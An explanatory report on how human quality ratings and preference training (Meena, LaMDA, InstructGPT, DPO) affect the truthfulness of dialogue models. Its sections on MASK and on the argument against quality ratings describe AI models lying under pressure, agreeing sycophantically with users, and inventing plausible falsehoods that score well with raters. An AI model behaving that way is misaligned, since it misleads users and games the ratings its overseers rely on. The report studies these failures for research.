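# Human quality ratings as training signals for dialogue models, and their effect on truthfulness

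## Learning targets, ratings and kinds of false statement

A dialogue model is a computer program that holds written conversations, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Developers build these models in stages. In one stage, many developers have paid people to rate the model's replies, then trained the model to produce replies that such people would rate highly. Raters mark whether a reply makes sense, whether it is interesting, or which of two replies is better. They may also consider whether a reply is true, but they can judge its quality without doing so. People have therefore long suspected that this training teaches models to produce false statements that sound right.

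### How a model learns, and from whom

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers run billions or trillions of examples of text and other content through a program and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but has learned to do nothing else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training texts are not labelled true or false. Given the words "Her birthday is", a base model will continue with a date because dates usually follow those words.

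Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on narrower material. Developers can give the model example replies to imitate. They can also let it produce its own replies and reward the good ones, which is reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward reflects what people prefer. For mathematics and computer code, developers often use a program to check the replies and base the reward on the result.

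These methods differ in their learning target, the quantity that training pushes a model to increase. For a base model, the target is the likelihood the model assigns to human text. For RLHF, it is a human rating predicted by a second model, which is trained on raters' past judgments. For checkable tasks, it is a score for correctness. If a true reply and a false reply score the same, that round of training does not favour the true one.

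The raters have mostly been crowd workers, people whom companies pay through online platforms to judge or write replies, usually without special expertise in the subject. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) at Google asked crowd workers to mark whether a dialogue model's replies were sensible, specific and interesting. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hired US workers in 2022 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and later through the freelancing site Upwork. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies train their models, more than 70% of these workers had a university education, and Anthropic did not select them by directly measuring the quality of their labels. For its later models, Anthropic has relied on outside data work platforms, which find and manage the workers.

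Conditions elsewhere in this labour market can be much worse. In *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) surveyed Egyptians who do paid online tasks and found average earnings of $1.22 an hour. Sixty per cent of respondents had a science or technical degree, and 83% gave financial need as their main motive. The survey covers work ranging from transcribing audio to "liking" videos, so it describes the workforce from which platforms can draw raters but provides little information about dialogue raters in particular.

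### One question, three replies

Suppose someone asks a model for the birthday of a little-known church organist, and the true date is 14 October. The model might reply "14 October", "3 March" or "I don't know".

Real models do invent dates. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

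**Truthfulness** concerns the match between what a model states and the world. **Honesty** concerns the match between what a model states and what it internally represents as true, its "belief" for short. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, wrote the two down as conditions, along with one for belief itself:

- Truthful: for every statement S, if the model states S, then S is true.
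- Honest: for every statement S, if the model states S, then the model believes S.
- Undeluded: for every statement S, if the model believes S, then S is true.

A model that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. Honesty alone doesn't guarantee that what the model says about the organist is true, because it may have the date wrong. In practice truthfulness comes in degrees, and a model is more truthful the less often it makes false statements.

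A model that believes nothing and states nothing meets all three conditions perfectly, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. This makes **abstention**, or declining to answer, important. A model can abstain by saying "I don't know" or, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, by asking for more context. If it abstains when asked for the organist's birthday, the user gets no answer but also no falsehood. But "I don't know" is also a claim about the model. If the same model readily gives 14 October when someone words the question differently, the abstention was at best mistaken. Instead of abstaining or giving a date, the model could say "sometime in autumn", which is less specific but true and useful.

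**Calibration** means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, so 30% of the answers it gives with 30% confidence should be correct. A model with no information about the organist could be perfectly calibrated by giving each day of the year a probability of 1 in 365. If it then had to name a day, it would almost always be wrong. The reply "3 March, but that is a pure guess" tells the user about this uncertainty, which "3 March" alone would hide.

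If the user writes "It's 3 March, isn't it?" about the organist's birthday and the model agrees because the user seems to think so, the reply is an example of **sycophancy**. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) sets a stricter condition for factual sycophancy: the model must endorse a claim that it would otherwise recognise as false. A model with no idea of the organist's birthday doesn't meet this condition, and it could be deferring to someone who knows the date, such as a relative. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) separates yielding out of uncertainty from yielding to please. Some tests don't make this distinction. They record a model's first answer, push back, and count any change as sycophancy, so a model that swapped one invented birthday for another would fail.

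### What counts as confabulation

The invented "3 March" is a **confabulation**, which is a plausible and specific false statement that a model produces in place of knowledge it lacks. Most papers call this "hallucination", but they use the word loosely. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Many studies count "I don't know" and a made-up date in the same error rate. Of 24 first authors Kim and colleagues surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should separate the two, but only four had done so in their own work.

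"Confabulation" is the narrower term, but researchers define it in different ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to generate it. In their example, a model asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a wrong one, given identical instructions. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained them.

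When a model answers a question wrongly, Kim and colleagues ask it again with different wording, instructions and settings. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion", because the model contained the knowledge. If no version does, and none of the model's answers expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. The labels stopped changing after about ten rewordings.

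The two definitions classify some errors in opposite ways. Farquhar and colleagues would call a wrong answer about sotorasib a confabulation, while Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion, because the model answers correctly on other attempts. A misconception that the model repeats under every wording is a confabulation for Kim and colleagues, but Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude it. Rates of "confabulation" from the two methods therefore cannot be compared directly. This report calls a false statement a confabulation if it results from missing knowledge, but not if it results from wrong information learned in training.

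No behavioural test settles that question perfectly. Kim and colleagues treat their confabulation rate as an upper bound on the knowledge that a model cannot reach, but this assumes that a right answer always reflects knowledge. The assumption causes little error for the organist's birthday, because ten independent random guesses would include the right date only about 3% of the time, but ten coin-flip answers to a yes-or-no question would almost always include the right one.

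### Three hard cases

A model with no information about the organist may guess a birthday, "14 October", and happen to be right, a chance OpenAI puts at 1 in 365. The statement is true, so it is not a confabulation, although the model produced it in exactly the way it would have produced "3 March". Truthfulness as a property of the model still captures the problem, since a model that guesses at hundreds of birthdays will state hundreds of falsehoods. Honesty is harder to apply, because there is no belief for the statement to match. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, would still call the guess dishonest because it was asserted without adequate evidence, a rule they take from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation. Evans and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without appealing to belief. Their proposed standard covers statements that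 are unacceptably likely to be false, where the system could have recognised this. A score that only compares one reply with an answer key gives the guess full marks.

Repeating a popular misconception is a different sort of failure. Evans and colleagues mention that GPT-3, a base model from 2020, would repeat that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. For the organist, imagine that a directory once misprinted the birthday as 3 March and dozens of websites copied it. A model trained on those sites states "3 March" every time anyone asks. It is untruthful but, so far as the word applies, honest. It has not confabulated, because it is reproducing what it learned, and better data would fix the error. How common such cases are depends on the question. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesized, as a working assumption rather than a measured result, that when a widely used model gets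 an ordinary trivia question wrong, it has more likely made something up than learned a false belief.

Finally, a model can state something that it internally represents as false. Suppose it gives 14 October whenever someone asks neutrally, but writes "3 March" in a press release for a client who would like the birthday to fall in spring. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *The MASK Benchmark*. They set a model a task that gave it a reason to state something false about a known fact. They then asked it about the same fact three times without pressure, added indirect yes-or-no questions, and took a consistent answer as its belief. They counted a lie if the model's statement under pressure contradicted that belief, but not if the model had dodged or showed no consistent belief. Among ten leading models of early 2025 with listed results, the share of lies ranged from 27% for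 Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. The tasks were designed to bring out lies, so these figures don't measure how often models lie in everyday conversation.

In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). More accurate beliefs are therefore poor evidence of greater honesty.

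*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true, honesty has no working definition. Evans and colleagues also worried that if developers reward both honesty and some convenient falsehood, a model can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reply that this follows only if honesty is defined only as saying what one believes. On their account, an act is honest insofar as it gives the other person good reason for trust, and self-deception gives none. Their account also counts some true statements as dishonest because they mislead, as when a woman, asked whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, truthfully answers that he has been ill for a fortnight but leaves out last night's date with him. This is probably closer to what people mean by honesty, but it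 is much harder to measure, and nearly all the experiments on dialogue models use the narrower definition.

### The argument against quality ratings

The words "3 March" can thus be an invention, a copied misprint or a statement at odds with the model's own belief. A crowd worker who reads the reply once sees the same words in each case, set against an alternative such as "I don't know". The argument that quality ratings make models less truthful starts from that worker's position and runs in four steps:

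1. Raters often cannot tell a plausible falsehood from a truth.
2. Rating scales mark down the admission of ignorance.
3. Training moves a model toward whatever scores well.
4. So training on quality ratings yields more fluent falsehoods.

The argument does not require a model to intend anything. Evans and colleagues likewise define an AI "lie" as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no pressure toward truth, regardless of what the system believes. They warned in 2021 that training on feedback such as clicks could produce such falsehoods, perhaps without the developers' knowledge. But they also listed reinforcement learning from human feedback, particularly from people who judge whether statements are true, among the methods that might make models more truthful.

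Researchers can test each step. They can show raters replies known to be true or false, compare the scores given to "3 March" and "I don't know", track which replies become more common during training, and count the model's false statements before and after it.

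## What raters are asked: sensible, specific, interesting

Whether a rating scale penalizes "I don't know" depends on the questions raters answer. Several studies took their questions from the evaluation of Meena, a chatbot Google presented in January 2020. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020) introduced a score for conversation on any subject, based on two questions about each reply.

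### Meena's two questions

Raters first had to use common sense to judge whether a reply was completely reasonable in context. If anything seemed off, because the reply was confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong, they had to mark it as not making sense. **Sensibleness** also requires consistency, so a reply that contradicts something said earlier in the conversation fails.

If the reply made sense, raters then decided whether it was specific. A reply that made no sense automatically counted as not specific. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" is not specific, because it would fit dozens of other remarks equally well, but "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is. **Specificity** here means fit with the conversation, not precision. "Sometime in autumn" is an imprecise answer to a question about someone's birthday, but a rater could still call it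 specific, because it would be an odd reply to most other remarks.

A model's sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the mean of two percentages: the share of its replies that raters find sensible and the share they find specific. If raters find 80% of its replies sensible and 60% specific, its SSA is 70%.

Under Meena's rating instructions, a false statement counts against the model. But raters did not have to look anything up, so they could only mark down falsehoods that they already recognised or that sounded wrong. For LaMDA, Google's successor to Meena, Thoppilan and colleagues collected separate ratings for groundedness and told those raters to check every factual claim with a search tool. Meena's scheme also uses the same mark, "does not make sense", for falsehood and gibberish, so nobody can work out from the SSA how many of the model's replies were false.

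Adiwardana and colleagues collected ratings in two ways. In the static test, every model replied to the same 1,477 conversation openings, and five raters judged each reply. Of these openings, 315 have one message, 500 have two and 662 have three. In the other test, a crowd worker started with "Hi!", chatted with the model about anything, and marked its replies during the chat. Free conversation can expose faults that only appear over many turns, such as repetition, but the only judge is the person steering the chat.

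Neither test examined a model's knowledge in much depth. The paper acknowledges that the 1,477 openings lack deeper factual questions, such as how fast a cheetah is. A model could therefore do well on them with very little knowledge.

### What a bot that knows nothing scores

To show why they needed the second question, Adiwardana and colleagues built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". On the static test, they compared it with DialoGPT, a Microsoft model trained on Reddit conversations.

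| | Sensible | Specific | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenericBot | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| DialoGPT | 62% | 39% | about 50% |

The bot with two stock replies wins if raters judge only sensibleness. Adding specificity reverses the order, as Adiwardana and colleagues intended. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (2020), Google Research's announcement of Meena, gave the same reasoning: "I don't know" is a sensible reply to any question but not a specific one, and chatbots used such replies much more often than people did because these replies cover so many situations.

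The first half of that claim is a little too strong. Raters rejected three in ten of GenericBot's replies as not sensible, and in examples from the paper they accepted "I don't know" in some contexts but not in others. This is reasonable, because "I don't know" doesn't make much sense as a reply when someone asks how you are feeling.

In free conversation, Meena had an SSA of 72%. A version with filtered replies and a tuned method for choosing words reached 79%, 23 percentage points above the best existing chatbot Google tested. People scored 86% in free conversation and 82% in the static test, so raters also found a fair number of human replies generic or odd.

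### How far raters agree

Raters agreed with one another 76% of the time on sensibleness and 66% of the time on specificity. These figures overstate how consistent the raters were, because people who answer at random also agree quite often. If two raters each said "yes" to a random 70% of replies, they would agree on 58% of them (0.7² + 0.3²).

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is the agreement above chance, divided by the most that agreement could have exceeded chance:

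α = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Meena's raters had an alpha of 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. Their raw agreement was about 76% and 66%, and the alphas imply that chance alone would have produced about 59% and 51%. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended an alpha of at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and about 0.67 for tentative ones.

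The overall scores can still be useful despite low agreement on single replies. The static test produced more than 7,000 judgments of each kind per model, and random disagreement mostly cancels out in an average that large. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) showed that such averages can be very stable. They had crowd workers chat with ten models and rate each chat from 0 to 100 on seven statements. They also included a model designed to give scrambled, random replies, and discarded the ratings of anyone who did not score it reliably lower than the others. This removed 30% to 44% of the workers. When they repeated the experiment, the models' scores correlated at 0.969 with those from the first run.

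Workers rated seven statements about whether the chatbot was robotic, interesting, fun, consistent, fluent, repetitive and on topic, but none about whether what it said was true. Averaging the ratings also doesn't correct mistakes that raters share. If all five believe the same myth, their perfect agreement will raise alpha even though they are wrong.

### A measurement, not yet a learning target

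Google trained Meena solely to predict the next piece of text in public social media conversations. It used these ratings only to measure the result, so any falsehoods Meena produced did not come from training on them.

The paper's main finding was that the two quantities moved together. Researchers usually report likelihood as **perplexity**, which measures how badly a model predicts real text:

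perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each piece of text)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations. Adiwardana and colleagues compared different versions of Meena and found that raters tended to judge those with lower perplexity, which were better at predicting human conversation, as more sensible and specific. A straight line relating SSA to perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA in free conversation (R² = 0.93) and 94% in the static test.

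This suggested that developers could get close to human scores just by predicting text better, but the finding covers only one family of models. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* that perplexity has not always correlated with human judgment elsewhere, and that changing how a model picks its words can alter ratings dramatically while perplexity stays the same. For example, the filter and tuned word choice raised Meena's SSA by seven points without changing what the model had learned.

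The correlation also gives no reason to expect a model's statements to be true. People in conversation often make confident statements about their own lives, and a model that predicts conversation well will make them too. Raters judged Meena's account of a trip to Fiji sensible and specific, though Meena cannot have taken the trip.

### Interestingness

Thoppilan and colleagues found that sensibleness and specificity became too easy to satisfy as models improved. A model could answer a question about how to throw a ball by saying that you pick it up and then throw it, which is sensible and specific but not much use. The researchers therefore added a third property, **interestingness**. Raters were told to mark a reply as interesting if it would probably catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or if it was insightful, unexpected or witty. They were to mark monotonous or predictable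 replies as not interesting.

Five crowd workers judged each reply, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe" to each question, and a reply was counted as having a property if at least three of them said "yes". The instructions told workers to choose the lower mark whenever they were in doubt. Workers who did not find a reply sensible were not asked whether it was specific or interesting, and both counted as "no". Workers who found it sensible but not specific were not asked whether it was interesting.

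For a single worker, this turns the three properties into a ladder with four possible results:

- not sensible: 0 out of 3
- sensible but generic: 1 out of 3
- sensible and specific, but dull: 2 out of 3
- sensible, specific and interesting: 3 out of 3

A falsehood that the worker notices gets the lowest rating, below "I don't know". This is the scheme's strongest protection for truth, but a falsehood can still get the highest rating if the worker misses it.

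The majority rule weakens this protection when only a few workers know the subject. If one of the five knows that a statement is false and the other four accept it, the statement counts as sensible. Thoppilan and colleagues say they did not examine patterns of disagreement between their workers, so their results would not show any such lone objections.

### Which chatbot would you rather talk to?

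In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), from the same year as Meena, Roller, Dinan and colleagues at Facebook instead showed raters two whole conversations side by side. One was with their own model, BlenderBot, and the other was with another chatbot. The raters said which speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long conversation, a measure of engagingness, and which sounded more human. BlenderBot beat Meena by 75% to 25% on the first question and by 65% to 35% on the second. *LEGOEval* (2021), which describes a toolkit for running such tests, repeated the comparison with 114 judgments and got 72% and 68% for BlenderBot.

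So the result holds up, but it is about how good the models are as company. Meena's raters at least had "factually wrong" on their list of faults. Roller and colleagues did not ask raters about facts, although they noted that models of this type invent knowledge. They also found that reply length was crucial, because raters took very short replies as lack of interest and very long ones as waffle.

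No single way of asking raters to judge dialogue models has turned out to be best. Smith and colleagues compared five methods, in which raters judged either single replies or whole conversations, and either rated one model or chose between two. Choosing between two replies worked well for models trained on different data. Comparing whole conversations brought out differences such as average length, and rating one model at a time worked well for models that differed only in size.

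Raters seem to agree more when asked more concrete questions. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, collected 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, then had experienced annotators mark each reply for 16 behaviours, such as ignoring the user or contradicting itself. Annotators agreed more on most of these yes-or-no labels than on five-point scales or comparisons.

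Two of the 16 labels separate mistakes about common knowledge from invented or inaccurate encyclopedic and expert knowledge, which Meena's raters had to lump together. Finch and colleagues checked which labels predicted the overall quality scores given by the students who had chatted with the bots. Common-sense errors were among the strongest predictors, while factual errors predicted quality poorly. This fits the idea that people mark down replies that sound wrong but miss errors they would have to look up. The result is not conclusive, because the chatbots made common-sense errors in about 15–20% of their replies, whereas one of the four invented facts in fewer than 1%, and errors that rare can't explain much of the difference in quality between conversations.

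Researchers still use the three properties, but some have dropped "factually wrong" from the wording. For *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (2024), raters judged sensibleness by whether they could understand the reply, so a clearly worded falsehood would easily pass. The question also hardly separated the three models with listed scores, which all got between 0.84 and 0.86. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward Decomposition* (2025) kept the tennis example for specificity, but its definition of sensibleness only asks raters to mark replies where the chatbot "did NOT make sense".

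### Four replies about a goldfish

Crowd workers are unlikely to have a view on an obscure organist's birthday, so a question on which people do have views is a better test of the scheme. Suppose someone asks how long a goldfish can remember things. The popular answer is three seconds, but the true answer is months. The table shows the marks that raters following LaMDA's instructions would probably give if they looked nothing up. These marks are inferred from the instructions, not measured.

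| Reply | Sensible | Specific | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." (honest) | Yes | No | No |
| "Eleven days, according to a 1987 experiment in Bergen." (invented) | Yes, unless it sounds odd | Yes | Probably |
| "About three seconds." (misconception) | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| "For months." (true) | Yes, unless the rater believes the myth | Yes | Probably not |

Only sensibleness has any connection with truth, and that connection depends on what the rater already believes. A rater can catch an invention that sounds absurd or contradicts an earlier reply, but not the experiment in Bergen, because nothing about it seems off. A rater who believes the misconception about three-second memory will accept the false reply and may reject the true one as factually wrong. The instruction to choose the lower mark when in doubt makes this more likely.

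Specificity ratings can identify evasion and stock phrases but not falsehood, because an invented reply is as specific as a true one. Interestingness ratings are probably worse, because they favour the unexpected. An invented experiment with a date and a place is more interesting than a vague phrase like "for months". A surprising truth would rate just as well, but a model that doesn't know one can only surprise the rater by making something up.

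The second step of the argument against quality ratings was that rating scales penalize admitting ignorance. The specificity rating does penalize a bare "I don't know", and GenericBot's score of 0% is the clearest evidence. The penalty was deliberate, because Adiwardana and colleagues wanted to stop chatbots from using safe replies to avoid answering. But a rater can't tell whether a model is avoiding an answer or doesn't have one.

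However, a reply loses marks for generic wording, not for ignorance itself. "I don't know how long a goldfish remembers things, but I'd guess more than a few seconds" would fit almost no other conversation, so a rater who follows the instructions should call it specific. It would then earn the same two marks, sensible and specific, as a dull but true answer. GenericBot never produced a reply like that, so its score is not evidence against such replies. A model trained to be specific could learn to admit ignorance in more detail, but an invented answer could earn the same marks or more.

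Whether an invented answer outscores "I don't know" depends on how often raters catch the invention. Let *d* be the probability that a majority rejects it as not sensible. If the invented answer is otherwise specific, its expected SSA is 1 − *d*, while a bare "I don't know" that raters accept as sensible gets ½. Inventing therefore scores higher if raters catch fewer than half of all inventions. If interestingness is also scored and raters find the invention interesting, its expected score is still 1 − *d*, but "I don't know" gets only ⅓, so inventing scores higher if raters catch fewer than two-thirds.

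The majority rule also affects how many inventions are rejected. If each of five raters independently had a 30% chance of noticing an invention, three or more would notice it only about 16% of the time. For a majority to reject two-thirds of interesting inventions, each rater would have to notice nearly 60% of them without looking anything up.

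## How ratings become a training signal

Google used ratings only to measure Meena. Two years later, it used them to train LaMDA. The model learned to predict how raters would judge a reply, and Google used those predictions to choose which replies the model gave and which texts it learned from.

### From votes to a discriminator

Thoppilan and colleagues first had crowd workers chat with LaMDA about any topic for 14 to 30 turns, which produced 6,400 dialogues. Their paper reports a total of 121,000 turns in the text but 61,000 in a table. The lower figure may include only LaMDA's turns, because it works out to fewer than ten per dialogue, below the stated minimum of 14.

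Other workers rated the replies, and the researchers turned the result of each three-of-five vote into a line of text containing the conversation, the reply, the name of a property and the rating. If someone asks "What's up?" and the reply is "not much", the line might end with "sensible 1" or "interesting 0". The researchers trained the model on these lines but corrected it only on the final number, so it learned to predict ratings and became a **discriminator**. It learned to predict safety ratings in the same way, from a separate set of 48,000 turns.

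One network both writes LaMDA's replies and rates them. Rating adds little computation because, once the network has processed a conversation and a reply, it only has to read the name of the property being rated and calculate the probability that a 1 comes next.

When a user writes to LaMDA, the model drafts several candidate replies and drops any whose predicted safety falls below a threshold. It ranks the rest by their predicted ratings and sends the user the top one:

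score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

The researchers gave sensibleness triple weight because this worked well for all their metrics. Before fine-tuning, the model also chose from 16 candidate responses at a time, but it ranked them by length and by the probability it assigned to them.

The researchers also used the discriminators to select training data. They scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from LaMDA's pretraining data, kept the 800,000 that came out as safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and trained LaMDA to write replies like those. The ratings only determined which existing replies LaMDA learned to imitate, so this was not reinforcement learning.

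### What the ranking formula favours

Suppose someone asks LaMDA how long a goldfish can remember things, and the candidate answers include "I don't know" and one that describes an invented experiment. The invented answer has a probability *s* of counting as sensible, 0.9*s* of counting as specific and 0.3*s* of counting as interesting. These probabilities are illustrative.

| Reply | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score |
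|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.90 |
| Invented answer, *s* = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 3.36 |
| Invented answer, *s* = 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 2.52 |

In general, the invented answer scores 3*s* + 0.9*s* + 0.3*s* = 4.2*s*, so it beats "I don't know" whenever *s* exceeds about 0.69. The triple weight favors "I don't know" here. If all three properties counted equally, "I don't know" would score 1.00 and the invented answer 2.2*s*, so the invented answer would win once *s* exceeded about 0.45.

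A more detailed admission would score higher. "I don't know exactly, but I'd guess more than a few seconds" might have probabilities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.10, for a score of 3.65. An invented answer would then need an *s* above 0.87 to beat it.

The true answer, "for months", has a probability *t* of counting as sensible. If it is specific and interesting in the same proportions as the invented answer, it scores 4.2*t*. It then outscores the invented answer only if *t* is greater than *s*, meaning that raters reject the false answer more often than the true one. If they accept each answer 90% of the time, both score 3.78. If the true answer is also less interesting, with an interestingness of 0.1*t*, it scores only 3.60.

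### LaMDA's results

If the simple argument is right, a model trained this way will make more unsupported claims. Thoppilan and colleagues measured the largest version of LaMDA, with 137 billion weights, after pretraining, after tuning for quality and safety, and after further training to use a search tool. All figures are percentages of replies.

| Stage | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Grounded | Informative |
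|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 | 57.9 | 41.3 |
| Quality and safety tuning | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 | 94.6 | 67.9 | 50.5 |
| Full LaMDA, with search | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 | 62.3 |

Every metric rose after quality and safety tuning alone. Among replies that made claims about the world, the share backed by a known source, called groundedness, rose by ten percentage points. The search tool added only about five more.

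LaMDA's groundedness improved even though the share of its replies that make a claim rose slightly, from 71% to 74%. Replies with unsupported claims fell from about 30% of all replies to 24%. The share of replies that make a claim is informativeness divided by groundedness. Both measures count the same supported replies, but informativeness divides them by all replies, while groundedness divides them only by replies that make a claim.

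The rating instructions probably explain part of the improvement. Under them, a reply counted as not sensible if raters recognised a falsehood in it, and sensibleness had triple weight in the ranking. Google's safety rules also covered potentially harmful misinformation, including claims that contradict expert consensus. Workers marked only 1,260 of 48,348 replies as unsafe for this reason, so the safety training probably mattered less. The researchers report quality and safety tuning together, so the effect of each can't be determined from their results.

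The low starting point probably helped too. One in five of the pretrained model's replies failed the sensibleness test, and a reply that doesn't make sense in the conversation may well get facts wrong too. Removing such replies would raise groundedness even if the raters knew nothing about the subject.

A more hopeful possibility is that the discriminator learned to penalize falsehood in general from raters who penalized only the falsehoods they recognized. It could then mark down errors the raters would have missed, because a large model learns many facts in pretraining that no single crowd worker knows. LaMDA's results fit this explanation and the others equally well.

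The results are good evidence that quality ratings don't always make a model less truthful, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that ratings favour falsehoods raters miss. Average truthfulness would still improve if tuning removed many obvious errors and added a few convincing ones. After quality and safety tuning, about a third of the replies that made claims still lacked support.

### From ratings to comparisons

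RLHF, rather than LaMDA's method, became the standard around the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). OpenAI had described the RLHF procedure earlier that year in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT model.

OpenAI screened, hired and trained about 40 contractors. They wrote example replies, which the model learned to imitate. For each request, they then ranked four to nine of the model's replies from best to worst. A single ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

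The next step turns these comparisons into scores. A **reward model** reads a request and a reply and gives a single number, *r*. Developers usually assume that these numbers are related to raters' choices by the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as:

P(raters prefer A to B) = exp(*r*<sub>A</sub>) / (exp(*r*<sub>A</sub>) + exp(*r*<sub>B</sub>))

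If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. Suppose raters prefer an invented answer about goldfish to "I don't know" three times out of four. The reward model should then learn a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, in favour of the invention. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of

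−log P(raters prefer the reply they in fact chose)

Only the difference between two scores affects this formula, so adding 100 to the score of every reply to a request wouldn't change the result. A high reward therefore means that raters would probably choose a reply over the alternatives, not that it is good in any absolute sense. Lambert notes that the chosen reply is often incorrect, and that every reply in a comparison may be wrong.

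Finally, the reward model takes over from the raters. The dialogue model writes replies to new requests, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. The quantity to maximize is:

average reward − β × drift

Drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It is the average of log(π/π₀) over the current model's replies, where π is the probability of a reply under the current model and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. This average is called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The constant β sets how heavily training penalizes drift.

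The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for replies similar to those that raters compared. Without it, the dialogue model could drift into strange replies that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, or give the same high-scoring reply again and again. For the final InstructGPT models, OpenAI also included some ordinary text prediction in the training, because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at standard language tasks.

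This objective has an exact solution, but computing it directly takes too much computation in practice. The ideal model's probability for each reply is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the goldfish example, suppose the starting model was equally likely to invent an answer and to say "I don't know". With a reward gap of 1.1 and β = 1, inventing an answer becomes about three times as likely as saying "I don't know". Lowering the penalty to β = 0.5 makes it about nine times as likely, so the same human preference changes the model more.

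### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues used this solution to do without a separate reward model. If the ideal model follows from the rewards, the rewards can also be worked out from the model. Apart from a term that is the same for every reply to a request, the reward of a reply is β log(π/π₀). That term cancels when two replies are compared, so the researchers could put the expression straight into the Bradley-Terry formula. In **direct preference optimization** (DPO), the model therefore learns from the comparisons by minimizing the average of:

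−log σ(β log(π/π₀ for the preferred reply) − β log(π/π₀ for the rejected reply))

Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)) turns a difference in reward into a probability. Each step makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. The adjustment is largest where the model's current ordering differs most from the rater's. The model doesn't have to write any replies during training, so the method is much simpler and needs much less computation. In tests with models of up to 6 billion weights, it matched or outperformed the usual reinforcement learning on summaries and short dialogues.

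Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model differently from reinforcement learning with a reward model, but both train it toward the answers raters prefer. If raters prefer an invented answer, both methods make that answer more likely.

Rafailov and colleagues argue for learning from preferences. A model should be able to recognise a misconception that half of all people believe, but it shouldn't assert it in half of its answers, as a perfect imitator of human text might. Preferences can correct this only if the raters are better informed than the people who wrote the text. Suppose half of the raters believe the misconception and each rater picks the answer they believe. Each answer then wins half of the comparisons, so the reward gap is zero and training doesn't change the relative odds of the two answers.

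### What a single preference hides

OpenAI's contractors gave each reply an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered 11 yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it contained a hallucination. But OpenAI used only their rankings of the replies to train the reward model. A false statement could therefore lower a reply's reward only if it led a contractor to rank the reply lower.

How much the ratings reflected truthfulness depended on the instructions and on each contractor's judgment. OpenAI told contractors to consider truthfulness, but when goals conflicted during InstructGPT's training, it put helpfulness to the user first. It told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only when they evaluated the finished models.

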